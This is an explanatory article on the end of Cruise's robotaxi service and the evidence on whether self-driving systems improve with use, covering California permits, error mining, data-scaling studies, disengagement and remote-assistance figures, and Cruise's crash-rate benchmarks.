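# The end of Cruise's robotaxis and the evidence on whether self-driving systems improve with use

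## Cruise, its permits and three meanings of improvement

Cruise was an American company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities until October 2023. Its parent, General Motors (GM), stopped funding the service in December 2024. Both companies had said for years that the cars would get better by driving. GM's *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) promised that after launch "the entire fleet will continue to get better". Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) described a "continuous learning machine" that took in data from every ride, and reported fourteen major software releases in fifteen months. Whether the cars did get better, and how anyone could tell, depends largely on what "better" means and who was in a position to measure it.

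Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013. GM bought control in 2016 for $581 million, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*, and later raised its share to about 90 per cent. The taxis were modified Chevrolet Bolts, small electric cars that GM also sold to the public. The 2018 version carried five lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), 21 radars and 16 cameras. Cruise made the sensors overlap because lidar gives precise distances, radar detects solid objects that reflect little light, and cameras supply the detail that helps to tell a cyclist from a signpost.

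### How the cars drove

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. In a filing to a state regulator, Cruise (2022) divided the work into perception, prediction and planning, and controls. GM's report gives the example of a car that needs to change lanes so that it can turn right at the next junction. Perception software combines the sensor readings with a detailed map into a three-dimensional model of the street. The model includes a van ahead, a cyclist, free road to the right, and an area behind the van that no sensor reaches, which the software marks as unknown. Prediction software estimates where each moving thing will go next. Ten times a second, planning software compares several possible paths and picks one, and the controls turn that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If another driver cuts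 into the right-hand lane, the planning software should already have an alternative, such as going round the block, so that the car does not sit in its lane waiting for a gap.

Cruise designed its system to drive only in certain places, at certain hours and speeds, and in certain weather. Engineers and Californian law call these conditions the system's operational design domain. The domain was narrow for Cruise's first paid service, which the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed in June 2022. The permit covered 30 cars on selected streets outside the dense downtown core, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and excluded driving in hail, sleet, snow, or heavy rain, fog or smoke. By December 2022 the state had approved a domain covering the whole city at all hours, including steep hills and roundabouts, at up to 35 mph, but Cruise still needed another approval to carry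 paying passengers under those conditions.

If a component failed, the car was supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. GM said the car would slow down, or pull to the side of the road and stop. Cruise also had remote staff who could advise a car when it sent a request for help, but who didn't steer it in real time. The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks this human backup matters more than the industry likes to admit. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he calls it the "unlikely hero" for dealing with odd situations, provided that companies get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance also makes the software harder to judge, because passengers may have trouble telling whether the car completed a ride alone or with help.

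### Who permitted what

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may use the state's public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment, which means commercial use outside a test programme. According to California DMV (2021), a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit had to identify the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicles were designed to drive themselves), show $5 million in insurance or a bond, and certify that it had tested the vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The manufacturer therefore made the first judgement of safety, and the listed conditions did not require evidence that the software was improving.

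To carry passengers, a company needs a separate permit from the CPUC, which regulates hired transport and requires the DMV's permit first. Companies could charge fares under the commission's deployment programmes but not under its pilot programmes. The main document in an application is a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as getting in and out, calling for help, and what happens after a collision. When San Francisco's transport agencies objected to Cruise's application of November 2021, the company used this split between regulators to argue that several of their concerns were for the DMV, not the commission, including whether the cars could respond properly to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. The commission approved the permit in June 2022, but conceded in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) that passenger service had so far been too limited to weigh the cars' risks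 against their benefits precisely. It widened the permit fourteen months later, and Commissioner John Reynolds was quoted in a press release from CPUC (2023) as saying that the data to judge the cars against human drivers did not yet exist.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Since 2021 it has also collected crash reports under its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system (ADS) was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order does not require them to report how many cars they run or how far they drive them. NHTSA therefore warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted its counts for exposure, so a company that reports more crashes may just drive more. Counts from before and after the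 2025 amendment also can't be compared directly, because the amendment added a property-damage threshold for less severe ADS crashes.

California has since tightened its rules. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase, prepare a structured safety case, and report miles travelled, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis are unchanged. Cruise's service, which ended before these changes, ran as follows.

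- 15 October 2020: the DMV allowed Cruise to test five cars without a driver on designated streets, at up to 30 mph and not in heavy fog or rain, according to SFBay's *Cruise gets green light to test driverless cars on SF streets* (2020). The company had held permission for supervised tests since 2015.
- 1 November 2021: Vogt took the company's first driverless ride, at about 11 p.m. on a Monday, as reported by Crowe (2021), in *Watch Cruise co-founder hail first driverless robotaxi in SF*. Members of the public could sign up for rides from February 2022.
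- 2 June 2022: the CPUC approved paid driverless service at night, the first such permit in the state.
- 10 August 2023: the CPUC let Cruise charge fares for driverless rides at any time of day.
- 24 October 2023: the DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) left the permit for supervised testing in place.
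- 13 May 2024: Cruise (2024) announced a return to automated driving in Phoenix, with safety drivers at the wheel. By October some cars in Houston had the safety operator in the passenger seat, still able to stop the car, as Mathews (2024), in *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*, reported.
- 10 December 2024: GM (2024) said that it would no longer fund the robotaxi work.

Where and when Cruise's cars drove changed along with its permits. Between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, the cars got newer software, but they also began driving at busier hours, on more streets and in a larger fleet. A comparison of the two periods reflects all of these changes.

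### Three things "better" can mean

One meaning of improvement is fault repair, where a known failure no longer happens in the same circumstances. A new driver who keeps scraping the same gatepost when she backs out of the drive, and then stops, has improved in this sense. Cruise could point to cases of this. After one of its cars hit a bus in March 2023, Cruise (2023) told NHTSA that the software had mispredicted how articulated vehicles move, and that an update on 25 March had fixed the problem across the fleet.

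One meaning of improvement is a falling rate of crashes or stoppages per mile under comparable conditions. A driver improves in this sense if she has fewer scrapes per thousand miles in her second year on the same commute than in her first. NHTSA relied partly on a claim of this kind of improvement when it closed an inquiry into sudden braking by Cruise's cars, citing company data in which hard braking became less common after software updates.

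Transfer to new situations means handling an event that was absent from past experience. For example, a driver who was never taught about horses comes round a bend and finds a loose one in the road, but she slows down, keeps her distance and stays off the horn. Transfer is the strongest of the three claims about improvement, and a driverless car depends on it whenever it meets something new on the street.

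Even extensive fault repair need not lower the failure rate, as Koopman (2018) showed with simple arithmetic. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average, and a company that tests it for a billion miles and fixes what it finds. The outcome depends on how many different kinds of surprise make up that average.

| | Few kinds, each fairly common | Many kinds, each very rare |
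|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Combined rate before testing | one per million miles | one per million miles |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | nearly all, about ten times each | about 1,000, or 1 per cent |
| Combined rate after fixing those kinds | close to zero, with luck | one per 1.01 million miles |

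In the right-hand column, the engineers have repaired about a thousand real faults and every repair works, but the car is only about 1 per cent safer. Their list of repaired faults would look as impressive as one from the left-hand column, and would probably be longer. A distribution has a heavy tail when events that are each very unlikely together make up a large share of the total. In a position paper he introduced in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that with such a tail, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe.

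The two columns are invented extremes, and nobody knows which one a real city resembles more. The calculation also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. If each of the thousand repairs also fixed 49 related kinds that no car had yet met, half the hazard would disappear and the rate would fall to one per two million miles. Repairs may not transfer to related surprises in this way, and more miles alone may be a slow way to achieve such transfer. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of very rare dangerous events and an enormous range of possible traffic situations, so that even millions of miles contain few examples to learn from.

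Problems per mile can also fall because the cars drive somewhere easier, even if nobody has fixed anything. GM reported that in 1,000 miles of automated driving, its test cars encountered emergency vehicles 270 times in San Francisco and 6 times in the Phoenix suburbs. A fleet that moved half its driving from San Francisco to those suburbs would roughly halve its encounters per mile with the same software. Conversely, Cruise's problems per mile could have risen when it extended its service from quiet nights to city days, even if each software release was better than the last.

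An improving trend is weak evidence about the latest release, which is the version passengers ride with. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that reliability can grow on average while individual updates make it worse. Engineers call a fault introduced by a new release a regression. Accidents are also too rare to show much of a trend. Disengagements, in which control passes from the system to a human during supervised testing, are more common, but the records need cleaning first because they include spurious events and miss dangers that nobody noticed.

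Even if the rate has really fallen on the same streets and with the same software, that shows little about other streets. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a way to keep some of a driving record's value when the operating domain changes and the record becomes uncertain evidence. The method combines the old record with weighted evidence from the new setting, then calculates a cautious bound that accounts for the whole range of starting beliefs consistent with the assessor's assumptions. A good record then reduces the number of new miles a company needs, but not to zero.

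Transfer can improve while the number of incidents rises. A car that meets its first street parade, stops well short and calls remote assistance has probably done the right thing, but it has also added a stoppage to the statistics. Transfer is the hardest of these claims to check from outside. An engineer can confirm a repair by replaying the old failure against the new software. Confirming a falling rate requires incident counts, miles driven and a record of the conditions. Before crediting a car with transfer, an outsider would have to know that nothing like the event had appeared in the road or simulation data behind its software, and only the company could know that.

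## How driving data became new software

The software on Cruise's cars stayed the same until engineers installed the next release, so a car that misjudged a cyclist one day would have made the same mistake in the same situation the next day. Engineers retrained the models on selected recordings from the cars, tested the new version and installed it across the fleet. Maps changed faster. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Cruise could send news of a construction site to every car within minutes.

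In 2019 Cruise wanted to update its "AI driver" more than twice a week. Hussein Mehanna, who ran its machine learning division, said that the fleet probably drove much further in a year than a person does in a lifetime, and he wanted the software to learn from all of it. Cruise reported fourteen major releases, or slightly less than one a month. The two figures may refer to different things, since one release can contain several retrained models, and neither measures how much better any version drove.

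### The Continuous Learning Machine

Cruise built a retraining process, which it called the Continuous Learning Machine, for the prediction part of its software. Even a crude prediction model, such as the single rule that cars follow their lanes, is right most of the time, as Cruise noted in the abstract of a talk at MLconf, a machine learning conference. But that rule fails on rare events, which are often the most dangerous.

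U-turns are an example. According to VentureBeat (2020), Cruise's cars saw fewer than 100 of them a day on average, and about half as many three-point turns. Going by Cruise's description of the process, a U-turn by an imaginary delivery van would have become training data like this:

1. The van slows and drifts towards the right-hand kerb. The prediction software expects it to park.
2. A few seconds later the van has swung left across the road and is heading back the other way. The system compares the path it predicted with the path the van took.
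3. The difference is large, so the case goes into the training set. Vehicles that stayed in their lanes as predicted stay out of it. This selection is called error mining.
4. The path the van took becomes the label, meaning the answer that the model should have given. Nobody has to mark it by hand.
5. A new model trains on the enlarged set.
6. The new model and the old one go through the same tests. If the new one does better, it goes into a release.

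Error mining matters because U-turns would otherwise be a tiny share of the training data. Suppose the fleet tracks a million vehicles a day and 100 of them make a U-turn. A model that never predicts a U-turn is right about 99.99 per cent of the time, and training on all the data would do little to correct it. If error mining keeps only the 10,000 worst predictions, and these include 80 of the U-turns, then U-turns make up 0.8 per cent of the new examples instead of 0.01 per cent, an 80-fold increase.

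Cruise said that its predictions for these manoeuvres had become highly accurate, but VentureBeat printed no error rates from before and after. The MLconf abstract also describes the whole process as running "without requiring human intervention", which is probably an overstatement, because someone had to decide what counted as a large error and which tests a new model should pass. Cruise was still working on how to find groups of cases worth collecting. In January 2024, after California had suspended the company's driverless permits, it applied for the patent *Automatic slice discovery and slice tuning for data mining in autonomous systems* (Bien, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which was later granted.

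### Why the car's own decisions need another kind of label

Prediction suits this method because the correct answer becomes clear within seconds, when the van has either parked or turned. The recording of the car's own behaviour is less useful because it shows what the car did, not what it should have done. If a car waits two minutes behind a double-parked lorry, the log doesn't show whether an oncoming driver would have slowed to let it round.

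One solution is to copy human drivers. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk for the robotaxi company Waymo, Vanhoucke warned that copying a human expert can mean optimising an incomplete goal. Waymo now also uses a separate model, the Critic, to search driving logs for poor behaviour, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains on those. The judgement of what was poor and what would have been better has to come from outside the log.

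Some decisions are hardly suited to learning from logs. Vogt told Fortune (2022) that a car's computers could freeze up like a laptop, and engineers have to choose in advance how the car then reaches a minimal risk condition. They must also choose what a car should do after a collision, a choice that became central to the events of 2 October 2023. A fleet has few collisions to learn from, and the right response may depend on where an injured person is lying. Cruise's cars could therefore have become much better at predicting U-turns while a badly chosen response to a crash stayed as engineers had written it.

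### What the process could miss

Error mining can only sort what the cars have recorded, so it could not have found the very rare surprises that Koopman's imaginary test fleet never met. A large fleet does help find more examples once one car has recorded the first. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* how Tesla's system saves about a minute of sensor data when it detects an odd case, then has many other cars look out for similar ones.

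The labels also depend on the car's own perception. If the software never registered a pedestrian, it made no prediction about her, so there was no error to find. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, partly solves this by running a second system over its recordings to find objects the car's software missed, but that system can't recover something no sensor picked up. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "The AI can only make sense of what it sees". He was arguing against rivals who rely on cameras alone, so Waymo had a commercial reason to say it, but the point holds for any set of sensors.

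New cities present situations that are missing from earlier data. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to meet pedestrians carrying surfboards, which had not appeared in its recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh or Singapore. Driving habits also vary by place. Waymo (2021) described how its software had learned where drivers position themselves before a turn, which differs from one junction to the next. Cruise argued that San Francisco was an unusually good place for its cars to learn. In its February 2023 post, it said drivers ran stop signs 46 times as often there as in the suburbs, but the MLconf abstract used the same figure for challenging situations in general. Even if the narrower claim is right, driving in San Francisco could teach a car a lot about stop signs without preparing it for pedestrians carrying surfboards.

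A retrained model can also get worse at something. For example, in a test of 1,000 scenes, a new model might fix 40 of the old one's failures but fail 15 scenes that the old one passed. It would be released because it had 25 fewer failures overall, despite the 15 regressions. Engineers can require a new model to pass every scene that the old one passed, but they can only test it on scenes they have. A Cruise car hit a bus in March 2023 because of a prediction failure, the kind of error that the Continuous Learning Machine was designed to find.

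### What simulation added

Cruise used simulation to create variations of events its cars had recorded. The company said that it generated millions of variations from road data and processed five petabytes of simulation data a day. Engineers might make the delivery van turn faster, start its turn later, or add a cyclist behind it. If a model handles all of these variations, the fix applies to more than the original event. This is a modest form of transfer to new situations, limited to those similar to events that a car has recorded or an engineer has imagined.

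Engineers also use simulation to check software fixes. After very heavy fog caused trouble in one San Francisco neighbourhood, Waymo (2023) evaluated the same scenario with a newer version of its software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that simply replaying a recording is flawed because the other cars do what they did on the day, whatever the tested car does. If the new software brakes earlier, the driver behind does not react, so the replay may show a crash or a success that would never happen on the road. Waymo therefore uses simulated road users that respond to the tested car.

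Waymo says that without a demanding Critic its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But according to the company's 2025 account, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic are all built on the same underlying AI model. If that model represents cyclists' behavior incorrectly, the simulated cyclists may behave as the driving model predicts, and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo has other checks, including human review before a release, but it has not published enough to show how often the three parts share a mistake.

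### Does more driving data make a better driver?

Researchers test driving models in two main ways. In an open-loop test, a model receives a recorded scene and produces a prediction or a plan, and the researchers measure how much it differs from what people on the road did. Nothing carries out the plan, so a mistake has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and each action changes the next scene.

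Waymo's researchers ran the largest study of this kind published up to mid-2025. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models of different sizes to look at five seconds of traffic and predict the next eleven. The prediction error fell steadily as they increased the computing power spent on training, along a curve of the form

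error = a × C^b + floor

where C is the computing power and b is negative. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of whatever error remains above the floor. To use ten times the computing power well, the researchers would have to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. They could not tell whether the floor reflects the real unpredictability of traffic or limits of their own set-up, such as the amount of data.

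The gains carried over to closed-loop driving. The researchers adapted the models to follow a route and had them drive through 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed if it caused a collision or travelled much more or much less of the route than the human driver had. Models with more training failed less often. The failure count combines collisions with differences in progress, so it doesn't show how much collisions alone fell. The study also increased model size, data and computing power together, so it's hard to attribute the gains to data alone.

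A bigger problem with using the study to support claims like Cruise's is that all of its data came from safety drivers driving by hand. The researchers left out every mile the system had driven. The study therefore shows that recordings of human driving help, but it provides little evidence about what a driverless service learns from its own trips. In a more relevant side experiment, the researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users and found that ten miles of observing them were as useful as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving. A driverless taxi records other people's driving all day, so it would presumably collect some useful data even if its own driving added nothing.

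Cruise's researchers also published a scaling study in December 2024, the month GM stopped funding the robotaxis. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) increased both their model and its training data by several orders of magnitude. The final model had 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 120 million stretches of driving. It handled scenes such as a lane change in heavy traffic better than a smaller model trained on less data. This research supported Cruise's belief in data, but it came too late to be evidence about the software that carried passengers in 2023.

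A study at the chip maker NVIDIA gives a less encouraging picture. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple model that turns camera images directly into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They kept the regions for training and testing apart, so the model always faced places it had not seen. If its error after 16 hours of data counts as 1, their fitted curve is

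error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^–0.396

At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.58, close to the floor of 0.543. The researchers estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 per cent improvement about 273,000. On this curve, no amount of extra data would cut the remaining error by more than about 7 per cent. The true figures for hours may be higher, because earlier versions of the curve mostly underestimated how much data the model would need. But the curve describes only one small model. A larger model reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the small model's limited capacity explains part of what looked like a shortage of data.

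In closed-loop tests, NVIDIA's gains stopped much earlier. The researchers measured how far the simulated car travelled before leaving the road on two quiet stretches of motorway. The distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. Waymo's models behaved differently, perhaps because they worked from a tidy description of the scene instead of raw images, and because the researchers compared models of the same design. NVIDIA's test was also narrow, since it used only two motorway scenes.

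The researchers partly attribute the gap to covariate shift. A model that copies human drivers learns only from the positions those drivers get into. When the model drives, a small error takes it slightly off course, where it has fewer examples to copy, so it makes a larger error. More data from good drivers does little to help, because they are rarely off course.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed how serious this can be even in a basic 90-degree turn. They ran six published driving models through 269 turns in simulators built from recordings of real roads. Four of the models had scores on a popular open-loop benchmark, where they produced successful plans for 86 to 95 per cent of turns. When all six models had to drive, they completed 36 per cent of turns on average, even though the rule for success was more lenient. Recordings of the human drivers passed on 88 to 100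 per cent of turns. Most of the models' failures involved no other vehicle. In closer tests of three models, turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction could make a model fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise completed.

They then trained a lane-keeping model on its own mistakes. The model drove in a simulator, a teacher program supplied the right action for each position it got into, and the researchers retrained it on the result. The share of turns it completed rose from 19 per cent to 51 per cent after training on ordinary driving logs, and to 76 per cent after training on its own driving. It also improved in two simulators where it had never trained, from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a system can learn from its own driving and apply the lessons elsewhere, and it lends some support to Waymo's claim that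 driverless miles have no substitute. However, the model still needed a teacher that knew the right action, and it made its mistakes in simulation, where they couldn't hurt anyone.

In the last part of the experiment, Gao and colleagues pushed the car off line at junctions and trained it to recover. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that had trained just as long without the new examples. But it completed no more turns when it drove by itself, so fixing the targeted fault left the failure rate unchanged.

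*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of driving models to see what they learned from extra data. A model that imitated human drivers improved in closed-loop tests as it was given more data, then levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes. The researchers also checked whether the model's internal signals showed where nearby vehicles were about to go. With more data, the model got better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions it still identified the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the model, its plan usually became safer, which suggests that Cruise was right to work on prediction. The results also suggest that an average over many ordinary scenes can hide a weakness in the few near-collisions.

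The choice of data may matter as much as the amount. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted driving clips by city and used small trial runs to estimate how quickly clips from each city would raise a model's score. They then repeatedly added the clip with the largest expected gain. The resulting model used 42 per cent fewer clips to match the score of a model trained on all of them. This supports the idea behind error mining, but the score comes from the same family of benchmarks on which models that could barely turn had scored nearly as well as human drivers.

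None of these comparisons tested the software on real roads. In announcing its scaling study, Waymo said the closed-loop results suggested that more data and computing power could improve "real-world AV performance" (also published by CleanTechnica as *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They may well do so, but the study measured simulated driving. Naumann and colleagues left out tests with real vehicles because of the effort and cost. *CLEAR* (2026), which trained a driving model by trial and error on 100 million simulated samples, also leaves the move to real roads for later research. The developers of the simulator described in *X-World 1.6* (2026) did put the resulting software on the road. Their test drivers noticed improvements, but the developers published no figures.

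## What the mileage figures show

Cruise reported figures from real roads mostly because California required it to. Each year, a company that tests with safety drivers must tell the DMV how many miles its cars drove themselves and how many disengagements occurred. It must count a disengagement when the technology fails, or when the safety driver needs to take over for the car to operate safely. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Cruise's reported miles per disengagement rose about eighteenfold in four years.

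| Year to 30 November | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Fall in rate from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,205 | 0.19 | – |
| 2019 | about 12,200 | 0.08 | 57% |
| 2020 | 28,520 | 0.035 | 57% |
| 2021 | about 41,700 | 0.024 | 32% |
| 2022 | about 95,900 | 0.010 | 57% |

In 2018 Cruise's cars had 86 disengagements in 447,621 miles, according to TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*. In 2019 they had 68 in 831,040 miles, and in 2022 they had nine in about 863,000. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* gives the average for 2021.

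The later averages fluctuate because they are based on few disengagements. Cruise said in a blog post, quoted by The Robot Report, that it drove more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2020. The average for all of 2021 was about 41,700, so on paper the cars got worse. At Cruise's usual mileage, the half-year figure probably came from fewer than ten disengagements, and one or two more would have changed it noticeably. The nine disengagements in 2022 are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles.

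### Testing the trend

Chance can't explain the whole decline. The most detailed analysis covers December 2017 to November 2019, when the reports first gave the exact date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, treated disengagements as recurrent events, the way engineers treat repeated breakdowns of a machine that somebody keeps repairing. For Cruise they had 304 cars, 154 disengagements and 1,278,661 miles. Their model for a single car is

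expected disengagements per day = λ(t) × x(t)

where x(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ(t) is the rate per thousand miles on that date, which all of the company's cars share. Multiplying by distance means that a car isn't marked down just for driving more. The researchers then looked for the curve λ(t) that best accounted for the dates on which disengagements happened. They tried three standard curves from software engineering, and a flexible one that could bend wherever the data required.

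The best of the standard curves for Cruise started at about 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles and ended at about 0.05. The flexible curve was bumpier but followed roughly the same path. The researchers also found almost no difference between cars in how often they disengaged, after allowing for mileage. If a few cars had caused most of the disengagements, Cruise could have lowered its rate by retiring them, without changing the software.

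Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same records with a simpler model of each company's monthly totals. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 per cent a month. When they allowed for more variation between months than chance alone would produce, the monthly fall was still between roughly 5 and 9 per cent, but they could no longer distinguish Waymo's slight decline from no change. Since both studies used the same two years of reports, the second is a check on the method and adds no new evidence about the cars.

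### Why fewer disengagements need not mean safer driving

Companies decide for themselves which takeovers to report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), a study sponsored by the DMV, says that the state never defined the requirement precisely enough to get uniform or complete reports. The technology writer Brad Templeton called disengagements a "messy statistic" in Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, because different teams report different things. Cruise's 2020 figure was for "reportable" disengagements. Suppose safety drivers take over 100 times in each of two years, over the same mileage, and the company judges 20 of these takeovers necessary in the first year but only ten in the second. Its reported rate halves although the cars drive exactly as before. Nobody outside Cruise can tell how much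 of its improvement, if any, came from changes in what it counted.

The disengagement rate also depends on where a company tests and which vehicles it uses. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, and its rate per mile rose almost fourfold. The company attributed the rise to a new vehicle, according to TechYes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. An analyst quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles attributed it to more testing in San Francisco. Either change could have raised the rate without the old software getting worse. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed, type of street or vehicle model, so easier driving conditions or a different vehicle could account for part of the decline in Cruise's rate.

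Disengagements have some value as a warning. Chen and Shladover cite a study by Song and colleagues, who concluded that 68 per cent of disengagements happened when a collision was otherwise imminent. But Pan and colleagues point out that the count misses hazardous driving when nobody takes over. A driver who has learned to trust the car may well intervene less often when it drives hazardously.

Between 2020 and 2022, Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 70 per cent. If that meant safer driving, crashes per mile should have fallen too, but Chen and Shladover found a very slight upward trend for supervised cars in San Francisco over the same years. The comparison is loose because the crash figures combine Cruise with Waymo, Zoox and Lyft, whose systems were at different stages. Even so, it does not suggest that crashes were falling along with disengagements.

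The disengagement reports also reveal little about the taxi service itself. They cover cars on testing permits, and a driverless car has no safety driver to take over. In the year to November 2023, 3.27 million of the 9.07 million test miles in California were driverless, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Companies stopped reporting disengagements and mileage to the DMV for cars operating under a deployment permit. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) still covers test vehicles and the times a safety driver took control.

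### How often the driverless cars asked for help

In late 2023, after a press report that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, Cruise confirmed that its driverless cars began a remote assistance session about every four to five miles. These sessions were about 20,000 times as frequent as disengagements, which occurred once every 95,900 miles.

Vogt objected that the figure counted sessions the car had opened, whether or not a person had then done anything. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, he said the cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it, and that many then resolved the problem before a person had looked. Many other sessions were confirmations that took seconds, and some were longer, with staff guiding the car through a tricky spot. The sessions took up 2 to 4 per cent of driverless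 time in total.

The numbers roughly fit his account. A car averaging 12 mph in the city would take about 22 minutes to travel 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4 per cent of that is 27 to 54 seconds. A typical session would be short, though a few could be long. Cruise also said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. With 20 cars on the road, each in a session 4 per cent of the time, an average of 0.8 cars would need that assistant at any moment. This is manageable on an ordinary night but leaves little spare capacity if many cars get stuck at once.

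A remote session and a disengagement are different events. A safety driver might not have taken over in most of the situations where a driverless car requested help, and the requests might have been sensible precautions. But given the rate of requests, the figure of 95,900 miles per disengagement does not show how far a Cruise taxi could travel without human involvement.

It is also a figure for a single year. Without the rate for 2022, or a breakdown of how many sessions needed a person, it can't show whether the cars were becoming more independent. Cruise may not have been trying hard to reduce the need for assistance. Gizmodo quoted Vogt as saying that assistance was already rare enough that there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further".

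### The first million driverless miles

In April 2023, Cruise made its main safety claim about its driverless cars, comparing their first million driverless miles with the record of human drivers in San Francisco. The cars had reached that total in February, driving almost entirely in the city, and had been in 36 collisions. One led to a reported injury, and the police held the other driver responsible. In five others, according to the company, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user touched a Cruise car that was standing still.

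A fair human benchmark was hard to find. Cruise noted that the usual American statistic, one reported collision for every 515,000 miles, implies that the average driver has one collision in about 45 years, fender-benders included. The statistic leaves out unreported crashes and mixes city streets with empty rural roads. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains that national records can't easily be narrowed to city driving because they give the type of place where crashes happened but not the miles people drove there. UMTRI worked with Cruise, GM and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on a better estimate.

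Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech studied 5.6 million miles that ride-hail drivers had driven in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, in cars fitted with recording equipment. Michigan had the larger fleet, while Virginia Tech had more precise instruments. Their combined estimate was 64.9 crashes per million miles, which Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* broke down by fault and severity. In September, Cruise (2023) used these numbers to revise its claims. The collision counts in the table are calculated from the benchmark and the September percentages. For example, 65 per cent fewer than 64.9 is about 23.

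| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise, in its first million | Reduction as published in April | Reduction as published in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable collisions | 64.9 | about 23 | 54% | 65% |
| Own vehicle the primary contributor | 32.45 | about 2 | 92% | 94% |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | about 3 | 73% | 74% |

Both sets of percentages describe the same million miles. In April, Cruise used a rougher benchmark of just under 20,000 miles per human crash, or about 50 crashes per million miles. Cruise's 23 crashes were 54 per cent fewer than that. The larger reduction in September therefore came from a higher estimate of how often people crash.

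Cruise made the important judgements about its own collisions. It reduced 36 collisions to about 23 by leaving out contacts that its sensors detected but a human driver would probably not have reported. This is reasonable in principle, since the sensors could register the tap of a hand. Cruise then decided which collisions its car had contributed to more than the other party, and which carried a meaningful risk of injury.

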